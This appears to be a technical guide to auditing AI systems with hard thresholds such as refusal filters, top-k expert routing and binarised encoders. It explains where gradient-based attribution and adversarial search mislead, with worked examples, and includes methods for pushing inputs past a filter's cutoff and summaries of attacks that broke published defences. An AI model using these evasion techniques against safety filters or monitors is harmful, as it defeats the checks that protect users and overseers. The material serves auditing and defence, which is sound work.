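# Auditing AI systems that contain hard thresholds

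## What gradients tell an auditor and what a threshold hides

Auditing an AI system means examining it to find out why it produces its outputs and when it fails. The auditor may be a regulator, an outside laboratory or a team inside the company that built the system. Much of the technical work relies on gradients, a tool from calculus. A gradient lists the rates at which an output changes with each input, or with each value inside the system, for very small changes. Developers train neural networks with gradients, so the software to compute them already exists, and auditors have reused it for their own work.

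AI systems also contain hard thresholds, which are steps whose output changes abruptly when a value crosses a limit or when the order of several values changes. A filter that refuses every request above a certain risk score contains one. Another example is top-k selection, which keeps the k highest-scoring items and ignores the rest. Mixture-of-experts language models use it to choose which few of their many small sub-networks ("experts") process each word. A gradient can be zero, missing or misleading around these steps.

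A toy filter shows most of the difficulty. It takes two inputs and computes

$$s = 0.6\,x_1 + 0.4\,x_2,$$

and it blocks the request when $s$ is at least 0.5. The graded number $s$ is the score. The yes-or-no result is the decision, $D$, which equals 1 when the filter blocks and 0 when it does not. The input (1, 0.5) scores 0.8, so the filter blocks it. The input (0, 0) scores 0 and passes; it will serve as the baseline, the neutral input for comparison.

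The gradient of the score is (0.6, 0.4) everywhere, so raising $x_1$ by 0.01 raises $s$ by 0.006. The gradient of the decision is (0, 0) at both inputs. A tiny change to (1, 0.5) leaves the score near 0.8 and the request blocked, and a tiny change to (0, 0) leaves the score near 0 and the request allowed. The decision's gradient does not reflect this difference because of the margin, which is how far a value must move before a threshold gives a different result. Here the score would have to fall by just over 0.3 from the first input or rise by 0.5 from the second, and a gradient describes only much smaller changes.

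### How software computes a gradient

An auditor can estimate a gradient by nudging each input in turn and rerunning the system, but a million inputs require a million extra runs, and the result depends on the size of the nudge. Automatic differentiation avoids both problems. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues explain in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (2015) that every numerical program is made up of elementary operations with known derivatives, which the chain rule of calculus combines into the derivative of the whole program.

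Baydin and colleagues use the example $y = \ln x_1 + x_1 x_2 - \sin x_2$ at the point (2, 5). The software first runs the program forwards and stores the intermediate results, then works backwards from $y$. The input $x_1$ affects $y$ through the logarithm, at a rate of 1/2, and through the product, at a rate of 5, so its derivative is 5.5. The input $x_2$ affects $y$ through the product, at a rate of 2, and through the sine, at a rate of about −0.28, so its derivative is about 1.72. One backward pass gives both derivatives, and would be enough even with a billion inputs. The whole calculation typically takes two to three times as much computation as running the function alone, plus memory for the stored results. In their timing test with 50 variables, this method took about twice as long as running the function, while nudging each input in turn took almost 29 times as long.

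The backward pass covers only the operations that the program executed. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) notes that when a program reaches an if-else statement, only the selected branch enters the record that the software differentiates. The toy filter ends in such a statement, which returns 1 if $s$ is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 0.5), the program executes "return 1", and the derivative of a constant is zero. The decision depends entirely on the comparison with 0.5, but the comparison adds nothing to the gradient, and no error message appears.

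The software correctly computes the derivative of the decision at that point as zero. *Smoothing Methods for Automatic Differentiation Across Conditional Branches* (2023) describes these gradients as exact to machine precision but of limited use for optimising programs whose branches depend on the input, since such branches typically create jumps. An auditor who wants to know how the decision responds to changes of ordinary size cannot learn that from the derivative.

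### Attribution, adversarial search and red-teaming

Attribution divides responsibility for an output among a model's inputs or internal parts. The natural first method is to multiply each input by its gradient, but this can fail even without a hard threshold. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU is the common network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 produced the whole change in the output.

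Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects gradients along the entire straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. The attribution to input number $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

in words, the distance that input travelled times the average slope along the way. In the flat example the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, the distance is 2, and $x$ gets its full credit of 1. For the toy filter's score the method gives 0.6 to $x_1$ and 0.2 to $x_2$. These add up to 0.8, exactly the difference between the two scores. That property is completeness: the attributions sum to the change in output that they are meant to explain.

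In practice, the software replaces the integral with a sum over sample points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the true change, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check the total and add points if it is off.

Adversarial search looks for an input that makes the system fail. The searcher picks a loss, which is a number that grows as the system gets closer to failing, and a budget for how far the input may move. A function rises fastest in the direction of its gradient, so the searcher moves the input along the gradient of the loss, recomputes the gradient, and pulls the input back whenever it leaves the budget. Suppose the auditor wants to get (1, 0.5) past the toy filter, may move each input by at most 0.4, and uses $-s$ as the loss. The gradient points towards lower values of both inputs,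 and one full step leads to (0.6, 0.1), where the score is 0.40 and the filter lets the request through. Any budget above 0.3 would have been enough. If the auditor runs the same search on $D$ instead of $s$, the gradient is zero and the search never leaves its starting point, which a careless reader could mistake for robustness.

Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, with people or other models writing the inputs. Gradients help both before and after an attack. A tester who has the model's weights can take the gradient of a loss with respect to the numbers that represent each word, and use it to shortlist substitutions. The tester still has to run each candidate to learn its effect, because a word can't be changed by a very small amount. Once an attack works, somebody needs to know which part of the prompt set it off. *The Attribution Contract for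 Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) lists this among the practical reasons for wanting attribution in language models.

All of this depends on what the auditor can access. Automatic differentiation needs the model's internals, meaning the weights, the intermediate values and the code that combines them. With access to scores only, an auditor can still estimate a gradient by nudging inputs, which takes one query per input. With access to decisions only, the estimate is nearly always zero, and near the cutoff it depends on the size of the nudge and reveals very little about the filter. For example, at a point where the toy filter's score is 0.499, raising $x_1$ by 0.01 flips the decision, which suggests a slope of 100. Raising it by 0.002 also flips the decision and suggests a slope of 500, while raising it by 0.001 changes nothing and gives an estimate of zero. Red-teamers who test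 a safety pipeline, meaning a model together with the filters that can block its inputs or outputs, often have access to decisions only, because a refusal may be all they get back.

### Changing a value inside the model

An auditor with access to a model's internals can also use activation patching, which means replacing an internal value, running the model again and measuring the change in output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The auditor runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal values, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one value with the saved one, and checks how far the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" have moved. Repeating this for many values shows which parts of the model process the landmark.

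Copying a value from a working run into a broken one tests whether that value is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying from the broken run into the working one tests whether the behaviour needs it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a component that responds only when two others, A and B, are both on. Restoring A alone in the broken run does nothing because B is still off, but corrupting A alone in the working run breaks the behaviour. An AND rule like this is a small hard threshold, so an auditor who patches in only one direction can miss a part that matters, even though patching uses no gradients.

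Each patch costs a full run of the model. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a shortcut that estimates all the patches from two forward passes and one backward pass. For an internal value $a$ and a replacement $a + \delta$, the true effect on an output measure $M$ and its gradient estimate are

$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta.$$

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a change inside a model by multiplying the gradient by the size of the change. For GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI language model, and a prompt of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), Nanda calculated that patching every attention head, a standard component, at every position would be about 30,000 times faster this way than running each patch separately. The estimates were decent for small pieces, such as the output of one head, but bad for large ones. Nanda presents the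 method as a way to generate hypotheses for stricter tests.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that the estimate's error consists mainly of a curvature term, which one more backward pass can compute, plus a smaller remainder that the paper can bound. The bound assumes that $M$ is twice continuously differentiable along the whole segment from $a$ to $a + \delta$, and a hard threshold on that segment breaks this assumption. In the toy filter, if we treat $s$ as the internal value and copy the baseline's 0 into the blocked run, the decision changes from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. The gradient of $D$ with respect to $s$ is zero, so the estimate is zero, and so is the curvature correction.

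This matters most when an auditor uses attribution patching to choose which real patches to run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) recommend it as a pre-filter, but they also found two classes of failure in which it misses components that matter. For the toy filter's decision, it would rank the score at the bottom of the list, even though the score alone determines the decision.

### Smooth stretches, kinks, flat regions and jumps

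The flat ReLU example and the toy filter both produce a zero gradient, but integrated gradients works on the first and fails on the second because the two functions have different shapes along the path.

| Shape | Example | Gradient there | Do gradients summed along a path recover the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | softmax, which turns scores into probabilities | exists and varies gradually | yes |
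| Kink | ReLU at zero | differs on the two sides; software returns one value | yes, for finitely many crossings |
| Flat region | $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ beyond $x = 1$ | zero | yes, if the function is continuous along the path |
| Jump | the decision at $s = 0.5$ | does not exist at the cutoff; may look ordinary on either side | no |

A kink, where the output is continuous but its slope changes suddenly, causes only local trouble. *Branch-Extended Automatic Differentiation* (Hückelheim, Larson and Menickelly, 2026) gives the example of the maximum of two numbers $a$ and $b$. A programmer can write it to return either $a$ or $b$ at a tie. Both versions are correct, but they give different derivatives there. Normally a path only passes through such a point, but the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists entirely of ties. On that line, integrated gradients would assign all the credit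 to whichever input the code returns at a tie, although the attributions would still add up to the correct total.

At a jump, where the output itself changes by a finite amount, the total goes wrong too. The original completeness result is easy to misread here, because Sundararajan and colleagues state it for functions that are "differentiable almost everywhere", which is true of the toy filter's decision. A footnote adds that the function must be continuous everywhere, which the decision is not, so this condition matters to anyone auditing a filter. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) argues that even continuity is too weak a condition, citing Cantor's staircase, a continuous curve that climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere. That objection matters mostly to mathematicians, since practical networks do not contain Cantor staircases. Recent statements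 of the result are more careful. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026), for example, claims completeness only where the function is smooth along the path.

### The change along a path

Let $h(t)$ be the output as the input, or an internal value, moves from its starting point at $t = 0$ to its end point at $t = 1$. Suppose that $h$ is smooth apart from a finite number $n$ of jumps, none of them at the ends. Write $J_i$ for the size of jump number $i$, meaning the value just after it minus the value just before. The identity is

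$$h(1) - h(0) = \int_0^1 h'(t)\,dt + \sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i.$$

The total change equals the integral of the derivative plus the sum of the jumps. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this in a few lines for mixture-of-experts models. On each smooth piece, the integral equals the end value minus the start value, so adding the pieces together leaves out only the jumps between them. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) had used the same split to explain credit scores from decision trees, which are step functions and so have zero slope almost everywhere.

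For the toy filter, the path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5), and the score along it is $0.8t$. The decision flips when the score reaches 0.5, at $t = 0.625$. The integral is 0, so the total change of 1 comes entirely from this jump. Integrated gradients computes only the integral, so it assigns zero to both inputs. Dividing the missing 1 between them is the separate problem of explaining a decision that crossed a cutoff.

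Taking more samples helps with a steep ramp but not with a jump. A ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a hundredth of the path has a slope of 100. Twenty evenly spaced samples will probably miss it, and if one lands on it the estimate is 100/20, or 5. A thousand samples put ten points on the ramp, and ten slopes of 100 divided by 1,000 give the correct 1. A jump has no width, so every sample lands either on a smooth piece or exactly on the threshold, where the software returns the ordinary derivative of whichever branch it executed. With $K$ samples that one value has a weight of $1/K$, which shrinks towards zero as $K$ grows. Xu and colleagues prove that the sum converges to the integral term only, even with second derivatives added, and in two real models going from five samples to twenty barely reduced their prediction error.

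An output that mixes slopes and jumps is more misleading, because its attributions aren't zero and so look less suspicious. If the toy filter instead reports 0 below the cutoff and the score itself from the cutoff upwards, its output along the same path stays at 0 until $t = 0.625$, jumps to 0.5, and then climbs to 0.8. Integrated gradients now gives 0.225 to $x_1$ and 0.075 to $x_2$. These figures look sensible and converge as the number of samples grows, but they add up to 0.3, which is 0.5 less than the change in output. Checking the total exposes this shortfall, but adding more sample points, the standard advice for a failed check, doesn't reduce it.

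The completeness check can also miss thresholds, because it measures only the net effect of the jumps. Suppose a third filter sends a request to human review when its score is at least 0.5 but below 0.7. Along the same path, the review flag changes from 0 to 1 at $t = 0.625$ and back to 0 at $t = 0.875$. The output is 0 at both ends and the attributions are all 0, so completeness holds exactly even though the path crossed two hard thresholds.

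## Listing the hard thresholds in a system

OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts language model, picks 8 of 64 experts in each of its 16 layers, so every token passes through 16 top-k selections before the model produces any output. A finished product adds filters before and after the model. The auditor therefore starts by following one request from its arrival to the final action and listing every hard threshold on the way.

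Hard thresholds appear in program code as comparisons, rounding, sorting, maximum operations and conversions to whole numbers. Some are in configuration files, and others are in filters that another company runs. For each threshold, the auditor records the value the system compares, the limit, what happens on either side of it, and whether an outsider can read the value or only the result. An auditor without the code has to work from documentation and test requests, and should treat the list as incomplete.

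The table follows a request through a typical system. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

| Step | Formula | True derivative | What automatic differentiation returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | text becomes a list of whole numbers | undefined, since text does not vary continuously | nothing; gradients stop at the vectors that represent the tokens |
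| Keyword rule | $\mathbf{1}[\text{text contains a listed word}]$ | undefined | nothing |
| Quantised value | $\Delta\cdot\mathrm{round}(x/\Delta)$ | 0 between steps, none at a step | 0 |
| Binarised value | $\mathbf{1}[x \ge \tau]$ | 0, none at $\tau$ | 0 or nothing, depending on the code |
| ReLU | $\max(z, 0)$ | 0 below zero, 1 above, none at zero (a kink) | the same, and usually 0 at zero |
| JumpReLU | $z\cdot\mathbf{1}[z > \theta]$ | 0 below $\theta$, 1 above, none at $\theta$, where the output jumps by $\theta$ | 0 or 1 |
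| TopK activation | $z_i$ if it is among the $k$ largest, otherwise 0 | 1 for kept values, 0 for the rest, none at a tie for the last place | 1 or 0 |
| Top-k routing | $\sum_{i \in T} g_i E_i(x)$, with $T$ the selected experts | that of the selected experts and their weights, none at a tie for the last place | the derivative for the current selection |
| Token choice | the token with the highest score | 0, none at a tie | nothing; the result is a whole number |
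| Decision tree | the value stored in the leaf that $x$ reaches | 0 inside a leaf, none at a split | usually nothing; common tree libraries keep no gradient record |
| Classifier cutoff | $\mathbf{1}[s \ge c]$ | 0, none at $c$ | 0 or nothing |
| Majority vote of $n$ | $\mathbf{1}[\sum D_i > n/2]$ | 0, none where the deciding vote flips | 0 or nothing |
| Refusal | a fixed message if $D = 1$, otherwise the model's answer | 0 while refusing, otherwise that of the answer's scores, none at the cutoff | the derivative for the current outcome |

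JumpReLU and TopK activations occur mainly in sparse autoencoders, which auditors use to break a model's internal values into features that people can interpret. The auditor's own tools therefore belong in the inventory too. (Developers train the JumpReLU threshold $\theta$ with a smooth stand-in, because its ordinary gradient is zero.)

The entry for routing should be more precise than "top-k". *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes routers that turn raw scores into weights with either softmax or sigmoid. Some models instead use top-p routing, which *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (Ghosh, Nguyen and Rinaldo, 2026) defines as selecting the smallest number of experts whose combined probability reaches a limit $p$. With top-p routing, a small change in probabilities can alter how many experts run as well as which ones.

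Software often returns a number even where the derivative does not exist. PyTorch's documentation page *Autograd mechanics* lists the rules that this widely used library applies in order. For a convex function, PyTorch uses the smallest slope that fits at the kink, which for ReLU is 0. For other functions, it extends the gradient from neighbouring points, and if several values are possible, it picks one arbitrarily. The square root gets an infinite gradient at 0.

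### Zero, missing and one-branch gradients

Gradients fail at hard thresholds because the auditor gets a zero gradient, no gradient, or a plausible gradient that describes only the branch currently taken.

The same cutoff can have a gradient of zero or no gradient at all, depending on how a programmer writes it. For scores between 0 and 1, the toy filter's decision equals $s + 0.5$ rounded down, and PyTorch returns a gradient of zero for that version. If the programmer writes the comparison $s \ge 0.5$ instead, the result is a true-or-false value with no gradient record, and requesting its gradient raises an error. PyTorch also raises an error for operations with random results, such as drawing the next token by chance. *Sample-Smooth Spaces* (2026), a mathematical treatment of programs that involve chance, includes comparison results, branch indices and labels among the values that must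 not be differentiated, and proposes marking these values in the program's types.

An error is the easier failure to handle, because nobody can mistake it for evidence of robustness. But the error disappears when a program combines a value that has no gradient with one that does. If a program multiplies the toy filter's decision by its score, PyTorch treats the decision as a constant. At the input (1, 0.5), it returns the gradient (0.6, 0.4), which doesn't reflect the jump at the cutoff.

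A one-branch gradient can have the wrong sign. Suppose a router selects the higher-scoring of two experts. Expert A has a score of 1.0 and an output of 1, while expert B has a score of 0.9 and an output of 5. *L2R* (Yang, Togo and colleagues, 2026) computes the weights with a softmax over all the experts, selected or not. The router selects A with a weight of 0.525, so the layer's output is 0.525. The gradient with respect to B's score is −0.25, because raising B's score reduces A's weight. An auditor using this gradient would predict that raising B's score by 0.2 lowers the output by about 0.05. Instead, the router switches to B, and the output rises to 2.62.

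*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that divides the weight among the selected experts only. With one expert selected, its weight is always 1. The gradients with respect to both scores are then zero, although the output jumps from 1 to 5 when B's score overtakes A's. The inventory should include how the weights are normalised, because this determines whether the auditor gets a misleading nonzero gradient or a zero.

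Refusals also produce one-branch gradients. When a filter allows a request, the gradient of the model's answer describes how the answer would vary if the filter kept allowing the request. When the filter blocks a request, the output is a fixed message, so the gradient is zero.

### Margins for cutoffs and selections

After listing the thresholds, the auditor needs to know how close real inputs come to them. For a single cutoff $c$, the margin is simply $|s - c|$. For top-k selection, the relevant distance separates the last item that gets in from the first that does not:

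$$\gamma_k = z_{(k)} - z_{(k+1)},$$

where $z_{(1)} \ge z_{(2)} \ge \dots$ are the scores in descending order. Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, prove that the selection stays the same if every score moves by less than $\gamma_k/2$. The factor of one half covers the worst case, in which the $k$th score falls while the next one rises. With scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 and $k = 2$, the margin is 0.1, so the selection is safe while no score moves by 0.05 or more. The gap of 0.3 between the top two scores has no bearing on it, because both items are selected in either order.

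Other steps need different measures of margin. A 3–2 majority vote changes if any one of the three winning votes flips, so its margin is the smallest margin among those three voters. For a decision tree, the auditor can measure the distance between each value tested along the path and its threshold, then use the smallest distance. This figure is cautious because the neighbouring leaf may hold the same decision. A keyword rule has no score, so the natural measure is the number of characters someone must change to avoid a match.

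A score margin also depends on the scale of the score. Multiplying the toy filter's weights and cutoff by 10 would leave its decisions unchanged but raise the margin at (1, 0.5) from 0.3 to 3. Hückelheim and colleagues address this in their rules for finding branches that a program nearly took. Their simpler rule compares the distance to the switching point with a fixed tolerance. It can list branches that no nearby input reaches and miss others that a nearby input could easily reach, because the program may shrink or magnify changes in the input before the comparison. Their alternative rule scales the tolerance by the gradient of the compared value. If each input may move by up to $\epsilon$, the toy filter's score moves by at most $(0.6 + 0.4)\epsilon$, so it can reach the cutoff only if $\epsilon$ is at least 0.3. With the larger weights, the minimum is $3/(6 + 4)$, which is again 0.3.

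This calculation is exact for a linear score and approximate for a curved one, with an error that can grow as the square of the distance. It also needs a usable gradient for the score, so it fails if another hard threshold lies between the input and the score. Testing thresholds one at a time has another drawback, because twenty nearby two-way thresholds give about a million combinations of branches. Hückelheim and colleagues note that some of these combinations may be unreachable by any nearby input.

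### How many real inputs lie near a threshold

To measure exposure, the auditor runs a sample of real requests, saves the value at each threshold, and counts the share of margins below a series of distances. If the perturbations are small and push margins up as often as down, these counts also predict how many decisions will change:

$$\text{share of decisions that flip} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho(0)\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta m|,$$

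where $\rho(0)$ is the density of margins just above zero and $\mathbb{E}|\Delta m|$ is the average amount by which a margin moves. Suppose 10% of requests score within 0.05 of the toy filter's cutoff, spread evenly over that range. The density is then 0.10/0.05, or 2. If rewording a request typically moves its score by 0.01, about 1% of decisions will flip.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) derived this estimate for the choice of the next token and tested it on models that had been compressed to save memory. On each collection of texts, the median ratio of measured to predicted flips was between 0.93 and 1.09. But the estimate only covers random movement, so it gives no protection against someone who picks the direction of the change.

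Low-precision arithmetic can spoil the measurement. In bf16, a common 16-bit number format, the scores in Felicio's models fell on a grid spaced 0.0625 to 0.25 nats apart (a nat is the unit for differences between natural logarithms of probabilities). The top two tokens tied exactly at a median of 1.16% of steps, and at 6.21% in the worst case. No margins fell between these ties and the first grid point above zero, which made it impossible to estimate the density near zero. Felicio recomputed the scores with a 32-bit output layer before measuring margins, and an auditor should do the same wherever the system allows it.

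Expert routing has very small margins. In OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, another open mixture-of-experts model, Felicio found a median gap of 0.047 to 0.078 nats between the $k$th and the next router score. Between 62% and 79% of routing decisions had a gap below 0.1 nats, so the last selected expert was at most about 11% more probable than the first rejected one. Near-ties are normal in these models, so an auditor can't dismiss routing thresholds as rare exceptions.

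### Expert routing under random noise

A small gap matters only if the scores move enough to close it, and a perturbation test directly measures whether they do. Yang and colleagues trained versions of OLMoE from scratch on 10 billion tokens, changing only the router. They then added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the router's input and measured how often the top expert stayed the same and how much the old and new sets of eight experts overlapped. The overlap is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

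| Router | Top expert unchanged | Overlap of the eight experts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear router | 97.4% | 0.968 |
| Linear router with bounded scoring | 98.5% | 0.981 |
| X-MoE, which scores by angle only | 95.7% | 0.968 |
| L2R with ordinary dot-product scoring | 67.3% | 0.831 |
| L2R with bounded scoring | 98.5% | 0.992 |

L2R first compresses the router's input to very few dimensions (two in these models). Its bounded scoring then limits how much a vector's length can affect the score. Without that limit, the compressed router changed its top expert for about a third of tokens under the same noise.

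The overlap is a better guide to hard thresholds here than the figure for the top expert, because the layer's output jumps only when an expert enters or leaves the selected set. If the top two experts swap places and both stay selected, the output changes smoothly. Exchanging one expert out of eight gives an overlap of 7/9, or 0.78, so the ordinary router's average of 0.968 is compatible with a changed set in up to 14% of cases. The top expert's figure of 97.4% makes the router look steadier than that.

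The test also shows that a margin should be judged against how far noise moves the scores. Yang and colleagues counted the gap between the top two experts as low when it was below 0.2. X-MoE's gap was low for 94% of tokens, yet it kept its top expert for 95.7%, because the noise moved its scores very little. In L2R, bounded scoring raised the average gap from 0.0105 to 0.1806. None of these figures measures $\gamma_8$, the margin that decides which experts run, so an auditor who repeats the test should also record $\gamma_8$ and try more than one noise level.

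### Coarse encodings and the belief in robustness

A hard threshold ignores every change smaller than its margin, so a system built from thresholds may seem robust. Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*, using classifiers that consist almost entirely of hard thresholds. A weightless neural network compares each input value with a series of limits and stores the results as bits. With limits of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the value 0.7 becomes 1110. The network divides the bits into groups and uses each group as an address in a lookup table. Each class has its own tables, in which training has marked the addresses that occurred for that class. The network chooses the class whose tables contain marks at the most addresses produced by the input.

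A perturbation that crosses no limit leaves the bits, and therefore the prediction, exactly as they were. For an input $x$ whose values may each move by up to $\epsilon$, Coutinho and colleagues count the limits within reach:

$$H_\epsilon(x) = \sum_j \sum_k \mathbf{1}\big[\,|x_j - \tau_{j,k}| \le \epsilon\,\big],$$

where $\tau_{j,k}$ is limit number $k$ for input value $j$. With the limits above, the input (0.34, 0.74) and $\epsilon = 0.07$, the count is 2, because the first value can reach 0.4 and the second can reach 0.8. A count of zero proves that no change within the budget affects that input. For the standard design with exact tables, the prediction is also safe if the winning class leads by more than twice the number of groups that contain a reachable bit. These guarantees come from counting limits around one particular input, and the mere presence of hard steps provides neither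 of them.

The experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, show how misleading apparent robustness can be. With four thresholds per pixel, random noise of a fixed total size lowered the standard network's accuracy only from 94.8% to 93.8%. The researchers then used simulated annealing, a trial-and-error search that needs the network's scores but no gradients. The search moved one pixel at a time just across a neighbouring threshold, kept the total change within the same limit as the noise, and succeeded on 90% of 200 images.

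Finer encodings made the search easier. The coarsest, with one threshold per pixel, filtered out the most perturbations, but the search still succeeded on 62% of images. The success rate rose to 75.5% with two thresholds, 90% with four and 95% with six. Accuracy on unchanged images stayed between 94.5% and 95%.

The position of the limits mattered as much as their number. A related network, BTHOWeN, places its limits where the training data are densest, so a small change can cross several at once. When random noise moved each pixel by 0.1, its accuracy fell from 95.2% to 10.1%, no better than guessing among ten digits. With the same number of evenly spaced limits, its accuracy was 94.2% before the noise and 94.3% after. An inventory should include the value of each limit, because two encoders with identical formulas can behave this differently.

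Coutinho and colleagues also perturbed the inputs of intrusion detectors, which classify network traffic as normal or malicious. On perturbed data from CICIDS, a standard dataset, detectors of the standard design kept an average accuracy of 84% in the two-class task but labelled 85% of the attacks as normal. Accuracy stayed high because most of the traffic was harmless. The detectors may have missed some of those attacks before the perturbation too. The altered records also may not correspond to traffic that anyone could send, so the test doesn't show that a real attacker could evade the detectors.

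## Testing whether the gradients can be trusted

An inventory of thresholds shows where gradients might fail, but the auditor still has to find out whether a particular gradient-based result is wrong. Much of what researchers know about this comes from failed defences against adversarial search, which are changes to a classifier meant to make it harder to fool. Many of these defences left the classifier as easy to fool as before, but seemed to work because the gradients were useless and searches that followed them failed.

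### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine came with evidence of robustness against attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the study's term for when a defence's design leaves an attacker without a useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, within the limits on input changes that the developers had set.

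"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" distinguishes three types of obfuscated gradients. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because of a non-differentiable step, such as a hard threshold, or unstable arithmetic. Stochastic gradients come from randomness while the model runs, which makes the gradient for one random draw a poor guide to the next. One defence that randomly switched off neurons fell to 0% accuracy once attackers averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, in which the chain rule multiplies so many derivatives that the product shrinks towards zero or becomes extremely large.

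Thermometer encoding is the clearest case of a hard threshold. It turns each pixel value into bits, as the weightless networks in the previous section do. Its developers combined it with adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images. They reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, when an attacker with full access could change each pixel by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. But images made to fool a different model, without any gradient from the defended one, cut its accuracy to 67%. An attacker with less information should not do better, so the gradient attack had to be faulty. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's gradient with that of a smooth stand-in (a technique called BPDA) and cut the accuracy to 30%. An adversarially trained network without the encoding kept 47%. The encoding had made the network easier to fool, because the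 network had trained against an attack that the thresholds weakened.

The study lists five warning signs of a broken gradient attack:

- One large gradient step succeeds more often than many small ones. The longer search should do better, so it has probably become stuck.
- An attack without gradients succeeds more often than an attack with them, although full access includes everything that lesser access allows.
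- An attack with no limit on the changes succeeds less than 100% of the time. Without a limit, the attacker could simply swap the input for a different one.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 points or more, finds failures that the gradient search missed.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate, although it permits every change that the smaller budget permitted.

The toy filter's decision shows three of these signs. A gradient search on $D$ from (1, 0.5) never moves, so raising the budget changes nothing, and removing the limit leaves the success rate at zero. But if random sampling moves each input by up to 0.4 in either direction, about 3.3% of the resulting points score below 0.5 and pass the filter.

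Random sampling becomes much weaker as the number of inputs grows, so a clean result from a system with many inputs is very weak evidence. Suppose a filter averages 100 inputs with equal weights and has the same margin of 0.3. Moving every input down by slightly more than 0.3 still gets the request through. But independent random moves of up to 0.4 mostly cancel out, and the score typically shifts by only 0.023. A drop of 0.3 is 13 times that, so even billions of samples would almost certainly find nothing.

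### Adaptive evaluation in 2020 and since

After 2018, developers began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence. In 2020, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences. Almost all had withstood their own developers' adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues defeated all thirteen with existing tools.

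The 2018 warning signs helped in several cases. One group of voting classifiers reportedly kept nearly 40% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel by 0.5. Since pixel values run from 0 to 1, changes of that size can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives that grey picture a single label, which is correct for at most one class, so 40% is too high to be believable. Another defence detected doctored speech recordings, and its developers' attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the changes. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the attack contained an error, corrected the loss function, and reached 100% success with small changes.

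The most relevant defence is k-winners-take-all, which replaces ReLU with a top-k activation. Its developers chose this activation because it destroys gradients. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the gap between the correct class's score and the next highest while changing an image by at most 0.1%. The gap stayed nearly flat, jumped to a new level and stayed flat again. A gradient gives the slope of one plateau but no information about the next. Tramèr and colleagues therefore estimated the slope over a wider area, using 20,000 random perturbations of the image at each step of their attack. This attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from 50.0% to 0.16%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the top-k activation.

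The original evaluation of k-winners-take-all included an attack without gradients, but it was a transfer attack, which crafts inputs against a similar model and tries them on the target. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time. Attacks that query the target directly can match gradient attacks if they run long enough, even when they use only the target's decisions. An auditor who compares attacks with and without gradients should therefore include one that queries the target.

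A search can also fail when the gradients are usable, as happened with another group of classifiers. Their developers had run only ten small gradient steps and reported 48% accuracy. Tripling the step size lowered the accuracy to 26%, and using 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Repeating the search from new starting points and adding a newer attack lowered it to 0%. Before drawing conclusions about gradients, an auditor should check that more steps and more restarts no longer raise the attack's success rate.

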